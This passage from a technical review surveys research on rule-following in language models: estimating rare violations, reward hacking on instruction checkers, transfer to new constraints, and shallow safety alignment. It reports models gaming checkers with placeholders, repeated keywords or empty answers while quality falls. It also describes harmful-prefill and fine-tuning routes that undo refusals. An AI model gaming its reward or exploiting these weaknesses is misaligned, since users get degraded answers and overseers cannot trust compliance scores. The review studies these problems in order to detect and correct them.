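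Of ALE's 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, at violation rates as low as a few in 100,000. Importance sampling on the same batches was often slightly more accurate, but it failed badly when the amplified model did not reproduce the trained model's failures. For one programming task with a true rate of 0.012%, its estimate was about 75 times too low, while ALE's was 31% too high. ALE also made large errors, including one estimate about eight times too low and another five times too high. All the tests used short code completions from Qwen3-8B with fixed prompts.

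### Searching for rare outputs

Other methods split a rare event into more common stages. A one-in-a-million event can be split into six stages with a 10% chance each, and each stage is easy to measure. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and periodically devote more samples to partial outputs that seem likely to end in a violation. They choose these outputs using the model's internal activations, so the method needs no second model.

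Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of possible continuations of a prompt and add up the probabilities of the violations they find. Because the search may miss violations but never overcounts them, the total is a guaranteed lower bound on the violation rate for that prompt. Their bounds ranged from about 10⁻³⁴ to 10⁻⁶ in cases where sampling with the same budget found no violations. A lower bound can prove that a model exceeds its permitted rate but can't certify that it complies.

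### Forecasting the worst prompts

These methods mostly study one prompt at a time, but a service receives many. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how dangerous the worst prompt will be in a much larger set than the one they tested. They measure the probability p that the model produces the unwanted behaviour on each test prompt, then extrapolate from the ten highest values. They assume that −log p for the worst prompts falls by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

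For example, suppose the worst 1% of prompts have a p of at least 0.01%, and the worst 0.1% have a p of at least 0.1%. With natural logarithms, −log p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor for each further tenfold reduction in the share of prompts gives 5.2 and then 3.9, so the forecast p for the worst of 100,000 prompts is about 2%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude because some forecasts missed by far more. The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test set and assumed that the new prompts came from the same source.

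The direction of an error matters as much as its size, because an underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examined such errors in small models by estimating how often random inputs would make a given token the model's top choice. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) had posed this problem. For the rarest tokens, methods that searched for suitable inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero.

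Parulekar and Liu's own method, which splits the event into stages, mostly did best when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, an older method that tended to overestimate could do better. Common error measures can instead favour underestimates. For example, the squared relative error is 81 for an estimate ten times too high, but only 1 for an estimate of zero.

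## Outputs that pass the test but fail the task

A trained model can also obey a rule but neglect the rest of the request. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, like <<title>>. A checker that looks only for the brackets accepts the literal answer "<<title>>". This is reward hacking, in which the policy earns a high reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted.

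Guo and colleagues found four common shortcuts: copying a placeholder, filling a list with empty entries, repeating a word or character to reach a required count, and copying section markers with nothing between them. In an example from *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), a user asked how a flower shop should price its pots and required an answer of at least 972 words that included certain keywords. The model repeated the keywords over and over.

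In these examples, the checker correctly passes outputs that obey the constraint. Reward hacking can also exploit violations that the checker misses.

### Rising compliance, falling quality

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models obey constraints with how well they answer the request. In one test, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an explanation that three judge models rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2.00, although this answer passed the checker.

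The published OLMo 3 checkpoints include three matched pairs from before and after reinforcement learning with checker rewards. In all three, the later checkpoint satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. The reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so these pairs can't isolate the effect of the constraint checks.

Yoon and colleagues trained models in five settings: Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without reasoning before the answer, and Tülu 3 with 8 billion. Each of the 95,373 training prompts combined a request with one to five constraints that code can check. They used GRPO, with the share of constraints met as the reward and a very small KL penalty (β = 0.001). On IFBench, whose constraints differ from those in training, average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while answer quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to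 2.96 out of 10.

Quality fell by 2.05 points where the base model had failed the check and the trained model passed, and by 1.26 points where both passed, so training made answers worse even when they already complied. One prompt asked for an explanation of a Python function, with no word used more than five times. The base model's explanation passed the check and scored 7 for quality, but the trained model's whole answer was "config".

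Answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities at the exact optimum of the penalised objective, so passing answers would stay about as good as before training. The 1.26-point fall therefore suggests that the damage occurs because training departs from that optimum, as it did when GPT-2 collapsed onto a few sentences.

### What the checker reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain the problem. For a request x, constraints c and an answer y,

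p(y | x, c) = p(c | x, y) · p(y | x) / p(c | x).

The first factor is the probability that the answer satisfies the constraints, which for a yes-or-no checker is b(y). The second is the probability of the answer given the request alone. The denominator is the same for every answer. The result is the filtered distribution built from the model's answers to the request alone.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

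log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | x, y) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x).

The checker reward stands in for the first term, but nothing in the reward represents the second. The KL penalty doesn't represent it either, because it compares the policy with the base model's answers to the request and constraints together. An answer such as "No. 0 1 2 3 4," can be much more likely for that combined prompt than for the request alone.

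The measurements fit this explanation. For Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning, training on the checker reward lowered the average log-probability per token, given the request alone, from −1.50 to −5.91. The typical token probability therefore fell from about 22% to 0.3%.

### Rewarding likelihood directly

Adding the missing term to the reward can teach a model to repeat itself. Yoon and colleagues added 0.1 · exp(ℓ) to the reward of answers that met at least one constraint, where ℓ is the answer's average log-probability per token given the request alone. The model's answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens on average, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 71% to 18%.

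Repeating a phrase raises an answer's average log-probability because a language model that has just seen the phrase several times predicts another copy with near certainty. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.5, and the model adds 200 tokens of a repeated phrase at −0.05 each. The average rises to (−75 − 10)/250 = −0.34, although the answer is no better.

Bayes' rule uses the total log-probability, which repetition always lowers, but maximising that total would favour nearly empty answers. Two tokens at −5 each have a total of −10, while a normal answer of 300 tokens at −1.5 each has a total of −450. Together, long answers can still have most of the probability, even though each one is extremely unlikely. Bayes' rule therefore gives a sensible distribution to sample from, but the single most likely answer can be poor.

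### A bonus with two limits

The method that Yoon and colleagues propose, CALIF, rewards a normal level of likelihood instead of the highest possible one. Before training, the base model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. The average log-probability of each answer, given the request alone, sets a limit: ℓ₀ for the answer with constraints and ℓ₁ for the answer without. During training, the reward depends on where a new answer's ℓ falls:

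- Below ℓ₀, the answer gets only the checker reward.
- From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁, it also gets a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint.
- Above ℓ₁, it gets nothing, even if it meets every constraint.

The lower limit withholds the bonus from answers that fit the request less well than the base model's own constrained answer. The upper limit removes the incentive to repeat. If ℓ₀ is above ℓ₁, no answer gets the bonus.

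GRPO scores each answer relative to others in its group, so a bonus of 0.1 can have a large effect even when the checker reward is 1. If all eight answers pass and four earn the bonus, the mean is 1.05 and the standard deviation 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A bonus of any other size would give the same advantages, which may explain why the method preserved quality at every bonus from 0.001 to 1. If four answers fail, two pass without the bonus and two pass with it, the passing answers get advantages of +0.90 and +1.09, so the bonus makes little difference. The bonus therefore matters most on prompts where the model already passes.

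Across the five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction by 7.7 percentage points to 34.64% and left quality at 4.59. The checker reward alone raised satisfaction by 18 points. Some of the difference came from nearly empty answers that met the constraints, but about 65% of CALIF's answers still broke a constraint. On three other benchmarks with broader criteria, CALIF beat the base model in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the checker reward alone beat it in 14.

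Further tests on Qwen3-1.7B show that the method needs both limits:

| Reward in training | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Quality (of 10) | Average log-probability | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checker alone | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checker and direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
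| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute. Raising β to 0.05 restored quality to 3.98, but constraint satisfaction was then only 23.00%.

Adding a reward from a learned judge of quality can also limit the loss of answer quality. Pyatkin and colleagues found that training Tülu 3 on constraint checks lowered its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. Adding a reward for human preference raised it to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell from 44.6% to 30%. Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with a bonus from a 30-billion-parameter judge on the same model. The bonus gave slightly better answers (5.43 against 5.23) but slightly lower constraint satisfaction (26.89% against 29.78%). CALIF needs no judge because it reuses the base model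 already kept during training for the KL penalty.

### How missed violations multiply

When the checker misses some violations, training can make the missed violations much more common. In the earlier example of a checker that misses 2% of violations, 90% of the base model's outputs are good and 0.2% are bad but pass. Suppose each bad output that passes earns 0.5 more task reward than a good one, and β is 0.1.

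The formula for the optimal policy shows that the extra 0.5 multiplies the weight of the bad outputs by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148, relative to the good ones. The bad outputs then have a weight of 0.2 × 148 ≈ 30, against 90 for the good outputs. A penalty of 1 almost eliminates rejected outputs, so the bad share is 30/(30 + 90), or about 25%. The checker would measure a violation rate near zero.

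The result depends strongly on the extra reward and on β:

| Extra task reward for missed violations | Bad share at β = 0.1 | Bad share at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22% | 0.22% |
| 0.2 | 1.6% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 98% |
| 0.8 | 87% | over 99.9% |

A larger penalty for violations would not help, because these outputs never incur it. Lowering the KL weight β would reduce the violations that the checker catches but increase those it misses. The KL penalty protects even less if the task reward is a learned score that occasionally overrates an output by a huge amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that when such errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls only slowly with size, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high reward, even after the KL penalty, with almost no gain in true quality.

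In the first row of the table, a pure pass-or-fail reward leaves the mix of passing outputs unchanged. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested whether this holds in real training, with a tiny model that learned single-digit multiplication. The checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each of 64 problems. Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. GRPO lowered this share by 10 percentage points when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and raised it by 66 points when all the problems shared one.

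The problems share the model's parameters, so rejecting an answer on one problem also makes it less likely on others, and accepting it makes it more likely. This effect disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model. The training step size also influenced whether the wrong answers became more or less common. If the result carries over to large models, a flaw that works on every prompt, such as copying a placeholder, is more dangerous than the same number of scattered errors.

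Violations that a test misses don't always become more common during training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained three small code models for 400 steps on tests known to accept some wrong programs. The share of rewarded programs that failed a stricter set of tests stayed flat in two models and declined in the third. The models made the same kinds of error before training, and samples from the base model predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs. Li and colleagues suggest that the share didn't grow because each flaw was specific to one task, but they have not tested this.

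### Signs of reward hacking

The clearest sign that a model is passing the test but failing the task is that quality falls as compliance rises. Detecting this requires a quality score that is not part of the reward. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) observed a model that answered medical questions taking a series of shortcuts. It first gave very short answers, then stopped searching for evidence, and finally answered in languages other than English, which the English-only checker could not assess properly. Each time a countermeasure blocked one shortcut, another appeared. Answer length alone is an unreliable signal. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), the checker's score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, with no unusual change in word counts.

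A drop in the likelihood of the answers given the request alone is easier to detect, because measuring it requires no judge. Checker-only training lowered this likelihood in all five of Yoon and colleagues' settings. A rise well above the base model's level is also suspicious, since it can indicate repetition.

Shrinking variety in the outputs is another warning sign. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises developers to watch for a steady fall in entropy per token from about 0.4 to below 0.05, and for sudden jumps in the KL divergence. According to the guide, such signals usually appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve shows a problem. But reinforcement learning often reduces variety even without reward hacking, so a drop in variety is only a reason to read the outputs.

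Growing disagreement with a second checker is a more specific sign. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a weak judge and had three stronger judges check the weak judge's verdicts. Among the criteria that the weak judge newly marked as met, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains why the trend matters more than the size of the gap. A constant bias shifts all of a judge's scores by the same amount, so it can't make one judge's scores fall while another's rise.

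A second checker can miss the same failures as the first, especially if both use the same list of criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges given the list preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the base model. Guo and colleagues instead use trap prompts that invite known shortcuts, and keep the results out of the reward so that the model can't learn to avoid detection. A model trained only on code checks took the shortcut on up to 66% of these prompts.

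Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that it is impossible to tell from the training record alone whether the checker accepts wrong outputs. If two tasks had the same checker verdicts, but every accepted output was right in one and some were wrong in the other, the prompts, outputs, rewards and gradients would have the same distribution in both. No monitor of the training record could tell the two tasks apart. Low likelihood or low variety can therefore raise suspicion, but confirming a problem requires an independent judgment of the outputs.

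Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a checker that tested only the last two digits. After GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When they also labeled a random quarter of the accepted answers as correct or incorrect during training, and used these labels to push the model away from errors, 95.2% were correct. The labels were always right, which human reviewers could not guarantee for a rule about meaning.

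## Constraints that were absent from training

Developers can write checkers only for the constraints they think of, and users ask for others, so how well a model obeys new constraints has to be measured separately. Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks. IFEval has 25 constraint templates, such as "use at least N words" or "include this keyword", each with a short program that checks it. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on it. Pyatkin and colleagues argued that most models had overfitted to these templates, and they tested this by building IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 other templates. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it at the time.

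### The IFBench training study

The same researchers wrote 29 new training rules, called IFTrain, and added the 25 rules from IFEval. They attached one or more of these rules to each of tens of thousands of ordinary requests, then trained several models with GRPO, using 16 answers per prompt and a reward for each rule obeyed. For these models, IFEval measures compliance with practised rules on new requests, while IFBench measures compliance with rules that were absent from training.

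For Tülu 3 8B, starting from its DPO version, the IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% and the IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. The last column below gives the share of the original failures that training removed:

| Rules | Before (%) | After (%) | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IFEval (practised)** | 81.1 | 92.2 | 59% |
| Format | 94.2 | 99.2 | 86% |
| Keywords | 79.3 | 95.4 | 78% |
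| Length | 68.6 | 89.3 | 66% |
| Upper and lower case | 82.9 | 92.0 | 53% |
| **IFBench (new)** | 25.5 | 44.6 | 26% |
| Format | 35.2 | 64.3 | 45% |
| Choice of words | 7.0 | 48.1 | 44% |
| Sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 | 27% |
| Counting | 45.3 | 53.1 | 14% |

The IFBench score rose by more points than the score on practised rules, but only because it started lower. Training removed more than half of the failures on practised rules and about a quarter on new ones. Counting improved least, although the model had practised counting letters and lowercase words. IFBench's counting rules involve items such as pronouns, conjunctions and people's names, which the model must recognise before it can count them. The category scores are rough because the 300 prompts are spread over 58 rules, with only a few prompts per rule.

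The AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.5 to 21.3, but scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning changed by less than 2.5 points.

Models that reasoned before answering did better on new rules. Pyatkin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, the pretrained model behind Tülu 3 8B, to write out its reasoning first. It scored 54.1% on IFBench, almost ten points above the trained Tülu model, although its IFEval score was lower, at 88.2%. A Qwen2.5 model trained the same way obeyed 71.1% of sentence rules. Hidden reasoning lets a model draft and count before it answers, which a rule such as "each sentence must have exactly two more words than the last" seems to require. But these runs also started from models without chat training and used no KL penalty, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

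### New values, missing categories and combined rules

Many templates contain a number, so a model can be trained on a rule but tested with values it has not seen. Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on one range of values and tested them on another. For "at most N sentences", N was between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in the test. These models consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test values did as well as those trained on the test range, and often better. The effect of the range suggests that training did not teach the models to count sentences in general, but it may also reflect how little training they had on short responses.

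The researchers then left one category of IFEval rules out of training at a time. Dropping length or keyword rules lowered the IFEval score most, while dropping case or format rules barely changed it. The simplest explanation is that the model mostly obeyed case and format rules already, since before training it scored 94.2% on format and 82.9% on case, but only 68.6% on length. It could also have learned case and format from the other rules. The score on the omitted category alone would be a better test, because the overall score dilutes the effect of any one category.

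Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt improved results on both IFEval and IFBench, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. One likely reason is that GRPO learns only from groups of answers with unequal rewards. If a model obeys each constraint 90% of the time, independently, all 16 answers in a group comply 18.5% of the time with one constraint, but only about 0.02% of the time with five.

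A high score on constraints seen in training doesn't guarantee a high score on new ones. To compare GRPO with DPO, Pyatkin and colleagues trained the same Tülu model on a set of 31,751 prompts. With GRPO, it scored 89.65% on IFEval but only 30.6% on IFBench, 14 points below their best Tülu model. They had kept only prompts that some existing model had answered while meeting every constraint. Of these compliant answers, 54% were to prompts with one constraint and 2% to prompts with five, so a shortage of prompts that combined several constraints may have limited transfer to new constraints.

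### How new the new rules are

The published lists of training and test rules overlap more than the word "unseen" suggests:

| Rule in IFTrain | Rule in IFBench |
|---|---|
| Put a keyword in sentence n, as word m | The same |
| Include a palindrome | Include at least 10 palindromes of 5 or more characters |
| Copy the text between two character positions | Copy the text between two word positions |
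| Use one keyword once and another twice | Use four keywords one, two, three and five times |
| Never repeat a word | Use no word more than N times |

Other IFBench rules, such as using only words whose length is a prime number, don't closely resemble any rule in the training set. Separate scores for rules that do and don't resemble the training rules would show how far the learning generalizes, but the study reports scores only by category.

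A larger change in the task removes most of the benefit. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain and, separately, on their own set, LIFT-Train. In LIFT-Train, the model drafts a document, and many rules apply to a single section, such as writing it in German. A judge model also checks that each section has the required content. After 180 steps, the scores were:

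| Test | Before (%) | After IFTrain (%) | After LIFT-Train (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each training set produced a large gain on the benchmark built to resemble it and very little on the others. Scores on the last two benchmarks, which have broader, human-written criteria, hardly changed with either training set.

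Transfer was much better when only the scope of the rules changed. Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B only on rules for individual sections, and its score on rules for the whole response rose from 0.604 to 0.805. Training on both kinds raised it to 0.896, so training on section rules alone produced about 69% of the full gain. Training only on whole-response rules produced about 47% of the corresponding gain on section rules.

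Yoon and colleagues also trained models on IFEval and IFTrain rules, in five settings, and their results show a similar limit. The gains on IFBench carried over to ComplexBench only for format, the criterion closest to the training rules, and only in four of the five settings. Scores for wording, meaning and usefulness fell in all five. The checker reward improved 14 scores on broader benchmarks, nine of them in the two settings with reasoning.

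### Studies that report wider transfer

Peng, Qi and colleagues drew a more optimistic conclusion from VERIF, which combines code checks with a judge model. Their training data covered five types of constraint (length, keywords, format, content and style), and the trained Tülu 3 model improved in most IFEval categories, including some outside these types. Its score on the third turn of Multi-IF, a multilingual, multi-turn version of IFEval, rose from 40.3% to 54.0%, although all the training data were single-turn and in English. Compliance with system prompts, a developer's standing instructions to a model, rose from 33.2% to 54.7%.

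Here "unseen" means that the category label, language or conversation format is new, though the rule itself may be familiar. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) extracted 8,887 checkable rules from about 5,000 of VERIF's training prompts. The most common rules required a given phrase (31%), a set number of paragraphs (22%) or a given opening (18%), followed by rules on forbidden phrases and word counts. IFEval has close equivalents of most of these.

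General chat performance was also better preserved in this study. On AlpacaEval 2, the Tülu model rose from 7.9 to 22.0, and a second model fell from 16.6 to 15.5. The judge's reward for style and content probably helped, but the Tülu model also started from an earlier version than the one Pyatkin and colleagues used. That version had much lower chat quality, so it had less room to decline.

Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, replaced the outside judge with one trained on the model's own answers. For each constraint that code can't check, they labelled an answer written with the constraint in the prompt as compliant and an answer written without it as non-compliant, then trained a classifier on these labels. The training covered 48 types of constraint. They counted IFEval and two other benchmarks as familiar and five more, including tests of writing, agents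 and long dialogues, as new. Averaged over eight models, scores rose by about 10 points on IFEval, 4 to 5 on the other familiar benchmarks and 2 to 4 on four of the new ones. The score on the fifth, a writing test marked out of 10, barely changed.

*Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same method, describes the constraints in its new benchmarks as "entirely different from training data". This is hard to establish, because training included 48 types of constraint, from JSON format to imitating an author's style. When the classifier alone supplied the reward, one model's score on Collie, a new benchmark, fell from 25.2 before training to 20.1. When the reward also included code checks, the score rose to 27.0.

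These results show that models can apply familiar kinds of rule in new settings, with modest gains on broader tasks. They are consistent with the weaker transfer to IFBench, which tests new rules in a familiar setting.

### Scores in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a public leaderboard, ranked Grok 4.3 first on 23 November 2026 with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. The best models still fail about one time in six. Their scores are weaker evidence of transfer than similar scores would have been in 2025, because the 58 rules and their checkers have been public since then and any developer can train on them. The leaderboard doesn't show whether a rule was new to a model.

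### Skills, templates and short answers

The results best fit the view that models learn operations, such as placing a keyword or copying a passage, and can reuse them in other rules that need the same operations, but that some of the learning stays tied to the wording and values used in training. The IFBench score rose by 19 points, which memorised templates alone can't explain, even allowing for the overlap between the lists. But a new range of numbers lowered the score, and training on IFTrain did almost nothing for LIFT-Bench, which is hard to explain if models had learned a general ability to obey rules.

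Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, showed how much wording alone can matter. They gave nine models the same 100 tasks, each with an exact word count, and changed only the sentence that stated the rule:

| Wording | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 54.9% |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. | 48.2% |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. | 36.7% |
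| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 33.8% |

A model that had mastered the operation and understood all four sentences would score the same on each. But the study didn't compare models before and after training, so it can't show whether practice on fixed templates caused the gap. Some sentences may be harder for a model to process. *MulDimIF* (2025) traces gains in instruction following mainly to changes in the attention modules, which combine information from different positions in the text. This doesn't settle the question either, because both skills and templates could depend on those modules.

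Training can also transfer to new rules in a less welcome way, when a model learns that short answers break fewer rules. When Goldstein and colleagues trained on IFTrain, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5. Suppose a rule forbids neighbouring words with the same first letter, and each pair of neighbours has a 5% chance of breaking it. An answer of 114 words then has a 0.3% chance of complying, and one of 28 words has a 25% chance, although the model has learned nothing about first letters. Consistent with this, Yoon and colleagues found that rules about words brought the largest gains in compliance, along with much shorter answers and the largest loss of quality.

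One experiment could separate these explanations. It would start from a list of operations, such as counting words, placing a keyword or copying a passage, and express each one in several wordings and two ranges of values. One model would train on half of the operations, using only some of the wordings and values, and a second model on the other half, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of gains:

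| What the model learned | Practised operation, new wording or value | New operation, short answers comply more easily | New operation, short answers don't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Separate operations | Gain | No gain | No gain |
| Giving short answers | Gain only where brevity helps | Gain | No gain |
| Obeying rules in general | Gain | Gain | Gain |

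The new operations would need starting compliance rates similar to those of the practised ones, since a model has little room to improve on a rule it already obeys. A judge not used in the reward would also have to confirm that each compliant answer still addresses the request.

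## Safety rules in situations unlike training

A model can break even a rule it has practised when conditions change. A chat model trained to refuse dangerous requests may later be fine-tuned further, answer in other languages, use software tools or meet users who want it to break the rule. The certificates described earlier do not cover these cases, because they assume that the model and its prompts stay the same. How well the model keeps following the rule depends partly on which part of the response the training changed.

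### The first few tokens of a refusal

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared two safety-trained chat models with their base models. The base models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers made every answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", these rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0% without any further training. Base models have learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal. Safety training can therefore reach a low violation rate by making such openings likely and changing little else.

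The safety-trained models seem to have learned this shortcut. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and on harmful text its token probabilities differed from the base model's mainly at the first few positions. When an answer already began with harmful text, the safety-trained models continued with harmful content more than half the time. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

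Reinforcement learning does little to correct the problem, because it scores only answers that the policy itself writes. Once the policy almost always opens with a refusal, it gets almost no practice at recovering from a bad opening. Adding a second logit to the earlier one-logit model shows how large this effect can be. Let p be the probability of a harmful opening, and q the probability that such an opening leads to a harmful answer. The violation rate is p·q, and exact gradients lower the two logits at rates of

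p(1 − p)·q for the opening and p·q(1 − q) for the continuation.

Suppose the probability of a harmful opening, p, starts at 70%, and the probability of a harmful continuation after that opening, q, starts at 99%. The opening's logit initially moves 30 times as fast as the continuation's. By the time p has fallen to 0.1%, q has fallen only to 98.9%. A test on ordinary prompts would find a violation rate of about 0.1%, but anything that caused a harmful opening would still lead to a harmful answer almost every time. Real models share parameters between positions, which may be why they sometimes recover after a harmful opening.

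Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, prove a related result for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. If the base model gives each next token a probability near 1 once a refusal has begun, the later tokens contribute little to the gradient at the start of training. The measurements fit this assumption only loosely, since the average next-token probability in two Llama models levelled off at around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues argue that much of the remaining probability belongs to other wordings of the same continuation, which would mean that the model is set to keep refusing even though the exact words are uncertain.

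Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give a different explanation in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. They argue that early tokens get stronger gradients than later ones because they influence every later prediction. As evidence, they report that penalising tokens the base model preferred more strongly than the safety-trained model did cut harmful answers after a harmful opening from 47.5% to 0.2%. This shows that leftover preferences from the base model matter, but it doesn't show that weak gradients are the reason they remained.

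### Teaching a model to recover

One remedy is to train the model on answers that begin with harmful text and then turn into refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, half the time placing up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. When the model's answer was started with a short harmful opening, the rate of harmful answers fell from 42–57% to 3–5%. Adding ordinary instructions to the training data limited the loss of general helpfulness, with the model's win rate on a helpfulness test falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

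Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested whether a Gemma model trained in this way would continue harmful openings of 500 tokens. It refused in 47–61% of cases, depending on the test set, while the original model almost never refused. The training therefore helped well beyond the first few tokens, but the model became less likely to recover as the harmful text grew longer.

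Other methods also affect later parts of the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged version of DPO made the model suppress unsafe tokens more strongly at positions 20 to 100, raising a measure of this suppression from 3.3 to 9.0. Bach and colleagues trained their penalty into the model and report 48–98% fewer successful attacks.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to recover from a bad opening, if training starts from one. An earlier section described this approach for mathematics, but its value for constraints was still an extrapolation. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that it works for safety rules. The paper's method, RECAP, starts some responses to harmful requests with unsafe reasoning written by another model, and rewards the policy for reaching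 a safe answer anyway. It starts some responses to harmless requests with reasoning in favour of refusing, and rewards a helpful answer. In the two-logit model, starting from a harmful opening sets p to 1, so the policy learns the continuation a thousand times faster than at p = 0.1%.

Experiments on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters compared RECAP with DAPO, the GRPO variant it builds on, using the same training data. On average, RECAP improved safety by 12.3% on directly harmful requests and 21.0% on adversarial ones, and improved the helpfulness of answers to harmless requests by 7.8%. Performance in mathematics did not decline. The safety gains also appeared on ordinary prompts without planted reasoning.

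### Fine-tuning on unrelated data

Developers often adapt a safety-trained model to a narrow task with data that contain nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues measured harmful answers before and after such fine-tuning, and tested a version of it that protects the opening tokens:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-7B-Chat, opening protected | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | – | 1.8% |
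| Summaries of dialogues | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

The protected version penalises departures from the safety-trained model, most heavily at the first five tokens. Qi and colleagues derive it from KL-penalised reinforcement learning with a separate weight for each position. It preserved most of the benefit of fine-tuning, though accuracy on the mathematics problems was 37.4% with protection and 41.7% without. Its success is further evidence that much of Llama's safety behaviour depended on the opening tokens. The Gemma column shows that the damage varies greatly between models.

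The choice of fine-tuning data also affects how much safety is lost. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless recordings chosen with a proximity filter raised the rate of successful attacks from single digits to as much as 87.12%. That is the worst result with selected data and is weak evidence about a typical dataset. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), researchers have also linked the damage to the small share of parameters that safety training changes, the dominance of pretraining data, and similarity between the fine-tuning data and the safety data.

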